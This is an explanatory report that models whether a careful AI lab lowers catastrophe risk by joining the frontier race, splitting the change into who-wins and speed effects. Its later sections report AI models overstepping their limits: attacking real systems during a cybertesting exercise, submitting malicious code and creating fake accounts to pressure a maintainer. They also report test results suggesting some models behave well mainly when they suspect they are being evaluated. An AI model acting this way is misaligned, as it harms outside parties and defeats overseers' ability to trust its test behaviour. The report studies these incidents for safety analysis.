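# Does a careful AI lab lower risk by joining the race? The effect on who wins against the effect on speed

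## Why a careful lab's entry has two opposite effects

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build AI systems that match or exceed people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Some of their founders believed that such systems could cause a catastrophe, and gave that danger as a reason to build them. They reasoned that if careful people didn't build powerful AI, less careful people would, and that the world would be safer with a careful builder in the lead.

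In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, the company concedes that it is building what it believes may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

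The case for a careful lab joining the race rests on three premises: powerful AI will arrive whether or not the lab joins, the care of whoever builds it makes some difference to how things turn out, and the lab has a chance of building it only if it joins. If all three are true, joining improves the odds that a careful lab wins. But joining can also affect when powerful AI arrives and how hard the labs press one another on the way, because a new lab hires researchers, raises money, buys chips and gives its rivals one more competitor to worry about. The same decision can therefore lower the risk through who wins and raise it through speed. The premises cover only who wins, so they don't show that joining lowers the risk overall.

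### How OpenAI and Anthropic explained their founding

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and that he thought it almost definitely could not. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first". This email, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, contains the basic argument for joining the race. A month later Altman added that safety should be "a first-class requirement" of the project.

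The public version was milder. OpenAI's launch announcement of 11 December 2015, signed by Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, did not mention a race with Google (OpenAI, 2015). They wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, it would be important to have "a leading research institution" that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. An institution well behind the front could not fill that role, so the founders had committed themselves to competing to be at the front.

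The competition for staff began at once. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later recorded that the founding team got $100,000 each. By February 2016 Musk was writing that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". This pay war shows why we can't judge a new lab's entry as though the other labs would carry on exactly as before, though it doesn't prove that powerful AI will come sooner.

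Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI had started out claiming it would build the technology in the right way, but that he and his colleagues did not feel its leadership was taking the matter seriously, and they left to do it themselves. This is the same argument as in 2015, except that OpenAI has replaced Google as the less careful builder.

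Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) added a reason to enter the race that doesn't depend on winning it. Anthropic argued that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, so safety researchers need an institution that has such models and puts safety first. It also acknowledged that safety research could itself bring dangerous technology into use sooner, and wrote that it had to do all it could to prevent that. For that reason it generally did not publish work that makes models more capable, and after training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, it chose to use the model for safety research before offering it to the public.

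Andy Matuschak, in notes on *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, found this unpersuasive. He objected that the essay doesn't discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs, or the incentives to accelerate that the company's founders, funders and employees would face. A lab can keep its discoveries private and still speed up the field if its presence alone leads rivals to spend more and wait less.

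### The terms

The *entrant* is the safety-motivated lab whose decision to join the race is in question. The *incumbents* are the labs that would race whether or not it joined. A lab can change roles. OpenAI was the entrant in 2015 and an incumbent when Anthropic's founders decided to join.

In this report, a race is any situation in which several labs are working towards AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if its builder gets it wrong. A lab finishes when it has built such a system, and the first lab to finish wins. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which an actor races if its decisions about AI development are driven primarily by the goal of getting to artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. AGI here means AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A careful lab would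 deny that it races in this narrower sense, and might be right. This report uses the broader definition because a lab's entry can change when powerful AI arrives and how much pressure its rivals face, whatever its motives.

A *lead* is the time by which one lab would finish ahead of the next. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a game-theoretic model of competing labs, measures a head start the same way and gives it a commercial value. With the paper's numbers, a lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of taking the market's main prize, against one in three when all three are level. The lab that finishes first may not win the prize, but a lead improves its chances enough to be worth competing for.

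Definitions of *catastrophe* vary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define it as the death of at least 100 million people or something of comparable moral weight. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing such dangers, refers more loosely to existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Gan counts only a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, and only during the last stretch of development. The threshold of 100 million deaths is the easiest to apply, and it covers catastrophes from misuse or war as well as from AI that escapes control.

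The first effect, the *winner-identity effect*, is the change in catastrophe risk that comes from changing each lab's odds of finishing first. Suppose two labs would build the same system in the same month, and tests would show the system deceiving its evaluators. One lab would hold the system back until it had fixed the fault, and the other would release it. If the entrant is the lab that holds back, and it wins in place of the other, the risk falls even though the system is built at the same time.

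The *aggregate-speed effect* is the change in risk from an earlier finish and a closer race, whoever wins. These two factors affect risk in different ways.

An *earlier finish* leaves less time for safety work. Suppose the incumbents would have finished in January 2032, but the entrant's money and ideas bring the finish forward to July 2031. A reliable test for hidden goals that researchers complete in autumn 2031 would then come too late, even if the entrant wins.

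A *closer race* means smaller leads, which push labs to spend less on safety. An incumbent with an eighteen-month lead can spend six months on testing and still finish first. If an entrant is only three months behind, the incumbent would lose first place by testing for six months, so it tests for two. Labs already face a commercial version of this pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that delaying a release for additional testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

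*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes both parts in a race between the United States and China. Such a race would probably leave the world less time to work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as their designers intend), and the fear that a rival might turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. A lab that joined the race because it was careful would feel the same fear.

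Gan's model suggests how large the speed effect could be on its own, because its labs are identical and none is a safer winner than another. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into making AI more capable. The model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. With two competing labs, this period lasts 27.7 months and the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three labs, it lasts 18 months and the probability is 75 per cent. With four or five, it lasts 14.6 months and the probability is 81 per cent.

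Gan arranged the calculation so that an extra lab adds no danger of its own at a given pace. The whole rise from 53 to 75 per cent therefore comes from labs racing harder against more rivals and finishing with less safety knowledge. Every lab keeps its safety work at 5 per cent of its computing power throughout, so the added risk comes only from finishing earlier, not from cutting safety to go faster. The percentages themselves deserve little trust, because Gan took the 75 per cent for three labs from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it, and describes the numbers as illustrative. The direction of the effect still carries over, as does the finding that one more lab can matter a good deal even if it is no more reckless than the rest.

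Neither effect is guaranteed. An entrant that turns out to be no more careful than the incumbents brings no safety benefit by winning, and one that mostly hires people who would have built the same systems elsewhere may barely speed up AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic were founded on the expectation that their effect on who wins would lower risk by more than their effect on speed raised it.

### The case that these labs mainly added a racer

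Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that expectation was badly wrong. In remarks on the quotation site Quotewise, he recalls that a conference on the looming risk of AI disaster led to OpenAI, which he calls "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He says the founders worried about secret elites getting hold of AI, when the problem was that "nobody knows how to build the thing". In his parody, they responded by opening up everything and accelerating everything.

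Yudkowsky has since extended the point to Anthropic. In a statement in Windows Central's *Experts are warning of AI's existential risks*, he calls OpenAI's management noticeably worse than the pack and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but adds, "None of this makes a difference".

This objection is strong because it does not depend on anyone's bad faith. If nobody knows how to build powerful AI safely, a careful winner fails about as often as a careless one. The effect on who wins is then close to zero, and any speed the entrant adds only raises the risk. But care might partly mean waiting until somebody does know, and a lab that is ahead and willing to wait would be a better winner than one that is not. In its current policy, Anthropic promises that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed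 until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A closer race can therefore make the careful lab less careful, as well as its rivals, which makes the two effects harder to separate in practice than in theory.

### What joining should be compared with

The effect of a lab's entry on risk is the probability of catastrophe with the lab in the race minus the probability if it had not joined. This effect depends on more than the safety of the lab's own models. A lab with the safest models in the industry could still raise the total risk by making its competitors move faster, while a lab with quite dangerous models could lower it by displacing a more dangerous competitor.

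Anthropic now also judges risk by the total from all developers, which it says is what matters to society. Its scaling policy once committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did, if necessary by pausing. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

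This is the right measure, but here it is applied to the decision to stay in the race, whereas the founders in 2021 were deciding whether to join. By 2026 the rivals had already adjusted to Anthropic's presence, and its withdrawal could not restore any months lost because it had joined. Leaving could therefore be a mistake even if joining had been one, so a good argument for staying does little to show that joining was right. The rivals' behaviour also may not be entirely fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing mainly about states, accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they argue that no opponent is certain to race and that racing oneself makes an opponent more likely to do so.

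Worried researchers can also work on safety without training a frontier system. They can study other companies' models, develop safety methods for anyone to use, or press for regulation. Anthropic's case for combining safety work with building is that the research it thinks most important needs frontier models and an institution that puts safety first. That research counts as a benefit of joining only where the same people could not have done it from outside.

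## Splitting the change in risk into two parts

When a careful lab joins the race, the overall change in risk combines the effect of a change in who wins with the effect of a change in speed. Separating the two requires a model in which either can change while the other stays fixed.

The illustrative model used here takes a standard rule for who wins from the economics of patent races, and a standard method for splitting the change in risk from demography. It uses round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, which aren't estimates for any real lab.

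### Who finishes first, and when

The race is the one in Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), where several firms compete to make the same discovery. Each firm's investment gives it a random completion date, and the firm with the earliest date takes the whole prize. The dates follow an exponential distribution, so a firm's chance of finishing in the next month, if nobody has finished yet, is the same in the tenth year of the race as in the first. Here the firms are AI labs, and that constant chance, expressed per year, is a lab's *arrival rate*.

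Suppose four incumbents each have an arrival rate of 0.05 a year. If their completion dates are independent, the rates add, giving a combined rate of L = 0.2. The first incumbent to finish then does so after 1/L = 5 years on average. The entrant is a fifth lab with the same rate, l = 0.05. If it joins and the others carry on as before, the total rate rises to 0.25 and the average wait falls to four years.

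Each lab's chance of finishing first is its share of the total rate:

Entrant's chance of winning = l / (L + l) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 20 per cent

This share is the same whether the race ends early or late. In Loury's race, the chance that a given firm has won by some date is its share of the total rate multiplied by the chance that any firm has finished by then. After four years, for instance, the chance that some firm has finished is 63 per cent, and the chance that the entrant has won is a fifth of that, or about 13 per cent. We can therefore look at who wins separately from how soon the race ends.

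### What waiting is worth

If an incumbent finished today, the probability of catastrophe would be r = 30 per cent. If the entrant finished today, the probability would be c. Safety researchers keep working while the labs race, so a later finish carries less risk. The model assumes that any winner's risk shrinks by the same proportion each year, at a rate of g = 0.1. An incumbent's risk falls from 30 per cent today to 27 per cent after one year, 18 per cent after five and 11 per cent after ten.

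*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) uses a curve of the same shape for two players racing to deploy AGI. The chance of a misaligned system falls exponentially with the time spent on safety research, so the first years of work reduce the risk most. But Tan's curve starts much higher. A player that deploys with no safety research is almost certain to cause a disaster, whereas the worked model starts from 30 per cent.

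The least certain number in the model is g. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how to pace AI development, notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. In Gan's model, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds, compared with about a tenth in this model. Gan's figure covers only the last stretch of development, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Still, g could easily be several times too low or too high.

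The risk of the race without the entrant, R0, is the average of the shrinking risk over all the dates on which the incumbents might finish. The chance that they finish in a short interval dt around date t is L e^(−Lt) dt, and the risk at that date is r e^(−gt). Multiplying the two and adding up over every date from now on gives:

R0 = rL / (L + g) = (0.3 × 0.2) / 0.3 = 20 per cent

This is slightly higher than the 18 per cent risk at the average finishing date. Finishing earlier than average adds more risk than finishing later by the same amount removes, because risk falls fastest at the start.

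With the entrant in the race, the total rate is L + l and the winner is sometimes an incumbent and sometimes the entrant. The same calculation gives:

Risk after entry = (Lr + lc) / (L + l + g)

If an entrant is half as dangerous as its rivals, with c = 15 per cent, the risk after entry is 0.0675 / 0.35, or 19.3 per cent, so joining lowers the risk by 0.7 percentage points. If it is only somewhat safer, with c = 25 per cent, the risk after entry is 0.0725 / 0.35, or 20.7 per cent, so joining raises the risk of a catastrophe by 0.7 percentage points, even though the lab is safer than every one of its rivals.

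### Why being safer than the rivals is not enough

The second result is surprising because, if every incumbent carries a risk of 30 per cent and the entrant carries 25, every race the entrant wins would seem to lower the risk.

Suppose that safety researchers will one day make a breakthrough that makes powerful AI safe in anyone's hands, and that the risks stay at r and c until then instead of shrinking gradually. If the breakthrough has an arrival rate of g, the chance that it hasn't happened by date t is e^(−gt), so the expected risk at every date is the same as before. We can now treat the breakthrough as another competitor in the race. Without the entrant, the incumbents finish before the breakthrough two times in three (0.2 out of 0.3), and the risk is 30 per cent when they do, which gives the overall risk of 20 per cent.

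Now the entrant joins, and the three rates add up to 0.35. With probability 0.05 / 0.35, or one in seven, the entrant finishes before both the incumbents and the breakthrough, and the world faces risk c. In the other six cases out of seven, either the incumbents or the breakthrough comes first. The odds between those two are what they always were, so the risk is R0. The risk after entry is a weighted average of the two:

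Risk after entry = (6/7) × R0 + (1/7) × c

The average is 19.3 per cent with c = 15 per cent and 20.7 per cent with c = 25 per cent, as before. In general, the weight on c is l / (L + l + g) and the rest goes on R0. Averaging 20 per cent with anything higher gives more than 20 per cent, so if the incumbents don't change their behaviour, entry lowers the risk only if c is below R0, and it isn't enough for c to be below r.

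The mistake was in what the entrant's victory replaces. When the entrant finishes first, the incumbents would still have needed another five years on average, and in a third of cases the breakthrough would have come during those years. So the entrant's 25 per cent risk replaces a 20 per cent risk, because the incumbents, though slightly more dangerous as winners, might have finished too late to do harm.

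Under the same formula, an entrant's size affects how much the risk changes, but not whether it rises or falls. If the entrant were as fast as all four incumbents together (l = 0.2), the risk would fall to 18 per cent with c = 15 per cent and rise to 22 per cent with c = 25 per cent. A small lab whose c is above R0 still raises the risk slightly, so it can't defend its entry by pointing out that it will probably lose.

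Founders of safety-minded labs have a strong motive to make the wrong comparison. In Tan's model, a player that believes its safety work is better than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals the harm from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two players' chances of getting alignment right. A player that thinks itself safer therefore has more reason to hurry the worse it expects a catastrophe to be.

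A lab can reasonably compare itself with its rival at the same date if the rival is about to deploy anyway. That comparison is too lenient for a lab deciding whether to join a race that may last for years more. In the worked model, a lab with c between 20 and 30 per cent is safer than its rivals but still should not join.

### Dividing the change between the two effects

To see how much each effect contributes, write the risk as a product of two factors:

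Risk = (average risk of the winner) × (share of risk left at the finish)

The average risk of the winner is the risk each lab would pose if it won today, weighted by its chance of winning, which gives (Lr + lc) / (L + l). The share of risk left at the finish is the part that safety research has not removed when somebody wins. On average, it is (L + l) / (L + l + g). Multiplying the two cancels L + l and gives back the formula for the risk after entry.

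| | Average risk of the winner | Share of risk left at the finish | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the entrant | 30% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| With the entrant, c = 15% | 27% | 71.4% | 19.3% |

The first factor falls from 30 to 27 per cent because a lab with half the risk now wins one race in five. The second rises from 66.7 to 71.4 per cent because the average wait drops from five years to four, leaving less time for safety work. The winner-identity effect is the part of the overall change due to the first factor, and the aggregate-speed effect is the part due to the second.

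The size of each part depends on which factor we change first. If we change the winner first, the average risk of the winner falls by 3 points. Two thirds of that risk is left at the finish, so the overall risk falls by 2.00 points. Speeding up the race then adds 1.29 points. If we speed up the race first, the risk rises by 1.43 points, because the faster race still has only incumbents in it. Bringing in the safer winner then lowers the risk by 2.14 points, because more of the risk is left at the finish and so the winner's care matters more.

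Both orders give the same total, a fall of 0.71 points, but the amount they attribute to each factor differs by 0.14 points. This difference arises only because both factors changed at once. With other numbers it can be large. In Gan's analysis of why labs race, competition for the market's main prize explains 91 per cent of the extra risk in one order and 39 per cent in the other.

Neither order is more correct, because the hiring and spending that give the entrant a chance of winning simultaneously make the race end sooner. The simplest remedy is to calculate the effects in both orders and average the results. The winner-identity effect is then −2.07 points and the aggregate-speed effect is +1.36, for a net change of −0.71.

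### Why the average is a fair rule

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published this way of splitting a difference in 1955. Demographers wanted to know, for example, how much of the difference between two places' death rates comes from one place having older residents and how much from people of the same age dying more often there. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) explains that Kitagawa multiplied each difference by the simple average of the other factor across the two places, so that neither place served as the standard for the other. She also offered a version with a third component for the interaction between the two differences. In the AI race example, that version gives −2.00 points for the winner, +1.43 for speed and −0.14 for their interaction.

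In the race, the mix of possible winners corresponds to the mix of ages, and the risk that remains when each kind of lab wins corresponds to the death rate at each age. When the entrant joins, the incumbents' share of victories falls from 100 to 80 per cent and the entrant's rises from zero to 20. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations*, which compares breast cancer survival in different Danish regions, notes that Kitagawa's method works for probabilities as well as rates, and for any quantity found by multiplying each group's share by a value specific to that group.

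With only two factors, each effect has a short formula, which Li (2017), in *Rate decomposition for aggregate data using Das Gupta's method*, gives for any product: the change in one factor times the average of the other. For the race this becomes:

Winner-identity effect = −(r − c) × (entrant's chance of winning) × (average share of risk left)

= −0.15 × 0.20 × 0.690 = −2.07 points

Aggregate-speed effect = (rise in the share of risk left) × (average risk of the winner)

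= 0.0476 × 0.285 = +1.36 points

The first line contains the safety gap, r − c, so an entrant exactly as dangerous as its rivals has no winner-identity effect. The second line is zero if waiting does not reduce the risk, because then g is zero and the full risk remains whenever the race ends.

Splits of this kind are most useful when the parts work in opposite directions, as Li shows with South Korea's birth rate. Between 1960 and 1970, the average number of children per woman fell by about two. Wider use of contraception lowered it by 1.23, later or less frequent marriage by 1.09 and abortion by 0.73, which add up to about three children. But women also breastfed for a shorter time, so they became fertile again sooner, which raised the average by 0.84. The total alone doesn't show that a large part of the decline was offset. Similarly, when a careful lab lowers the risk by 0.71 points overall,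 its effect on who wins lowers the risk by 2.07 points, but its effect on speed cancels almost two thirds of that.

A more general argument for averaging comes from game theory. The *Shapley value* is a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among the people who took part. Each person gets the average of what they added on joining, taken over every order in which the group could have joined. The same rule works for the factors in a calculation. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only this rule has together: the parts add up to the whole, the order of the factors makes no difference, a factor that never affects the result gets nothing, and if the quantity being split is multiplied by a number or added to another quantity, the parts are multiplied or added in the same way.

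Any of these would be hard to give up here. A split that didn't add up to the whole change would leave part of it unexplained, and one that depended on the order of the factors would let supporters and critics of a lab each pick the version they liked. With two factors there are only two orders, so the Shapley value and Kitagawa's two-part method give the same answer, and each effect gets half of the 0.14 points of interaction.

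Reporting the interaction separately, as Kitagawa's three-part version does, would also be correct. The choice affects only how we describe the change. Whether the lab should have joined depends on the total, which is −0.71 points under any of these rules.

The table gives the average split for entrants with different levels of risk. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Entrant's risk (c) | Risk after entry | Winner-identity effect | Aggregate-speed effect | Net change |
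|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.1% | −4.14 | +1.29 | −2.86 |
| 15% | 19.3% | −2.07 | +1.36 | −0.71 |
| 20% | 20.0% | −1.38 | +1.38 | 0 |
| 25% | 20.7% | −0.69 | +1.40 | +0.71 |
| 30% | 21.4% | 0 | +1.43 | +1.43 |

The aggregate-speed effect hardly changes from the top row to the bottom, while the winner-identity effect shrinks from more than four points to zero. People who disagree about how careful a lab is therefore disagree almost entirely about the winner-identity effect. Even if this entrant could never cause a catastrophe, as in the top row, it would lower the risk by less than three points, because it wins only one race in five.

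### What the model assumes

Because the arrival rates are constant, a lab that has worked on the problem for ten years is no closer to finishing than it was at the start. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, criticised economists' standard race models for this assumption and built one in which a firm's chance of success depends on its accumulated knowledge as well as its current effort. The constant-rate race is the special case of that model where past work has no effect.

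The assumption of constant rates affects the break-even point because it means the incumbents always have another five years to go on average, however late the entrant wins. If the incumbents have been learning, they may be close behind. Suppose an incumbent would certainly have finished one year after the entrant. Without the entrant's win, the extra year of safety work would have cut the risk from 30 to 27 per cent, so an entrant with c = 25 per cent would be an improvement. The model therefore sets too strict a standard for an entrant that beats its rivals by a few months, and the right standard for such a lab is closer to r than to R0.

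Waiting also does no harm in the model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using existing models, which adds up for as long as people use them. A pause stops only the first. If the systems that exist before anyone finishes are already dangerous, each year of waiting is worth less than g implies, and the aggregate-speed effect is smaller and could even change sign. In Gan's model, a slower race is more dangerous if nobody learns anything from safety research.

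The rate of safety progress, g, is held at 0.1 whether or not the entrant joins, which leaves out Anthropic's argument that a careful lab at the frontier can do safety research that others can't. For the entrant with c = 25 per cent, a modest rise in g, from 0.1 to 0.1125, would bring the risk back down to 20 per cent and cancel the harm of joining. The entrant, one lab among five, would have to raise the whole field's rate of safety progress by an eighth, on top of what its researchers would have achieved from outside.

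The model also assumes that if the first lab to finish avoids a catastrophe, the danger is over, even if a less careful lab finishes a month later. This makes the winner's care as valuable as it could be, so the winner-identity effect of −2.07 points is a generous estimate of the entrant's benefit.

Finally, the model assumes that the incumbents neither speed up when the entrant arrives nor cut back on safety because their leads have shrunk. The +1.36 points therefore include only the risk added by an earlier finish, not any added by a closer race. Real competitors do react. Doraszelski recalls that when the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998, the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply increased its pace the following year. In the worked model, a much smaller reaction would wipe out the benefit of the entrant with c = 15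 per cent, because the incumbents' combined arrival rate would only have to rise from 0.2 to 0.225.

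## How much safer the careful lab is than its rivals

In the worked model, the lab whose entry lowered the risk was 15 points safer than its rivals, with c at 15 per cent and r at 30. If that gap were halved, the effect of changing who wins would also halve, from −2.07 points to −1.04, which is too little to offset the risk added by the faster race.

Both c and r depend on what a lab would do at the end of the race. By then it has a system that could cause a catastrophe, probably running on its own computers before any customer has access, and a rival may be only a few months behind. The risk depends on how thoroughly the lab tests the system, how closely it monitors it, and whether its leaders would give up first place to fix a fault. The founders' intentions are weak evidence of this, since OpenAI's founders also meant to put safety first and nearly every developer believes it is the careful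 one. A lab's present reputation is somewhat better evidence, provided its habits would hold up under the pressure of the last few months.

Nobody can observe r or c, because no lab has finished the race. Researchers can compare how the companies behave now and how their current models behave in tests, and judge how much of the difference would last.

### What the companies do

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators, from whistleblowing rules to tests for dangerous capabilities. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, and the other five companies scored below 0.9.

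Anthropic scores 0.38 points higher than OpenAI on safety, roughly the difference between a C and a C+. It scores two full letter grades higher than xAI, which received 0.65. The safety gap therefore depends heavily on which rival would otherwise have won.

The part of the index closest to risk at the end of the race is "existential safety", which covers a company's strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control, its internal monitoring and its safety research. Anthropic received a D+, the same grade as OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left because they thought it wasn't careful enough. Google DeepMind received a D and the other six companies an F. The reviewers called even the leaders' efforts "entirely inadequate".

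These grades rest mainly on what companies publish. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims, that it struggles to tell poor safety from poor transparency, and that its method may undervalue a company's safety culture. Four of the nine companies, including xAI, didn't answer its survey. A secretive lab could therefore be safer than its grade suggests, and a lab that writes good documents could be more dangerous. The reviewers may also be biased. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of them have strong concerns about advanced AI, and quotes Mistral's complaint that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. Even a fair grade can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, so with a lead of 0.38 points, c could be half of r or almost equal to it.

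Choices that require a company to give something up are harder to fake than policies. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic also decided its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public. Both decisions are evidence of restraint, though the institute's reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements".

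Neither decision shows that the company would give up its place in the race. A lab can keep a model from its customers and still use it to build the next one, and outsiders know least about this internal use. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, warn that labs have repeatedly not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. If the first catastrophic system does its damage before release, safeguards on public products will have done little to prevent it.

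### How the models behave

Testing the models directly doesn't rely on what companies write about themselves. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. Anthropic again did better than some rivals but not clearly better than OpenAI.

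Such tests cover misuse by customers. So does the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A model could refuse every request for a bioweapon and still do serious damage while carrying out a task that nobody thought harmful. Models' behaviour when they work alone for hours is more useful evidence about the danger of losing control of AI. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in this kind of behaviour, with downloadable models doing worst.

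The most revealing comparison began with a hacking exercise run in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Several models took part, with access to the internet and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to the company's own Mythos 5, in 43 attempts. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack failed. AISI said its own test design had "to some degree" made the incident possible, The Record reported.

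In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking challenges for AISI to test whether other models would do the same. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
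|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Which lab developed a model predicts very little about how dangerous it is. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both misbehaved in AISI's July exercise, and the model from the lab with the best safety grade was by far the more dangerous. Between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, that lab's model was the less dangerous one. A race can end with any of a lab's models, including one much worse than those before and after it.

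The reversal may also be smaller than it looks. Anthropic's newer models often suspected they were in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may have behaved well because they thought someone was checking, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra, on the other hand, might attack less often if it thought its targets were real, since in 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. Even GPT-5.5's clean record is doubtful, because when it held back it mostly cited practical obstacles that a more capable model might have overcome.

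OpenAI has had serious incidents of its own. In July it admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and compromised accounts on four other online services, as TechSpot reported. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google.

The number of these disclosures is a poor basis for ranking the labs, because a lab that never looked for such incidents would have had none to report. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It later came across a fourth that the search had missed, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The incidents do show that being at the careful end of the industry has not stopped a lab's models from breaking into strangers' systems.

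### How competition changed a careful lab's promises

A careful lab may behave more like its rivals as the race gets closer, because each precaution then puts it at a greater disadvantage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is the best-documented example.

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed the company to putting stricter safeguards in place when a model reached a given level of dangerous capability. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic revised the policy several times in 2024 and 2025 before giving up the commitment to pause.

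The promise had some effect while keeping it was manageable. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on a stricter level of protection, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company says the policy pushed it to develop these filters, at a reasonable cost. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. If rivals become safer in this way, r falls and the gap narrows, but everyone benefits.

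The gap can also narrow because the careful lab becomes less careful. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes it as the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic argued that it would be dangerous to pause alone, and also gave more practical reasons for the change.

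One reason was that Anthropic's tests could not show clearly when a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models exist by the time such studies end. Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic thought that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, and cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security "currently not possible". It could have defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the point of the policy. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition".

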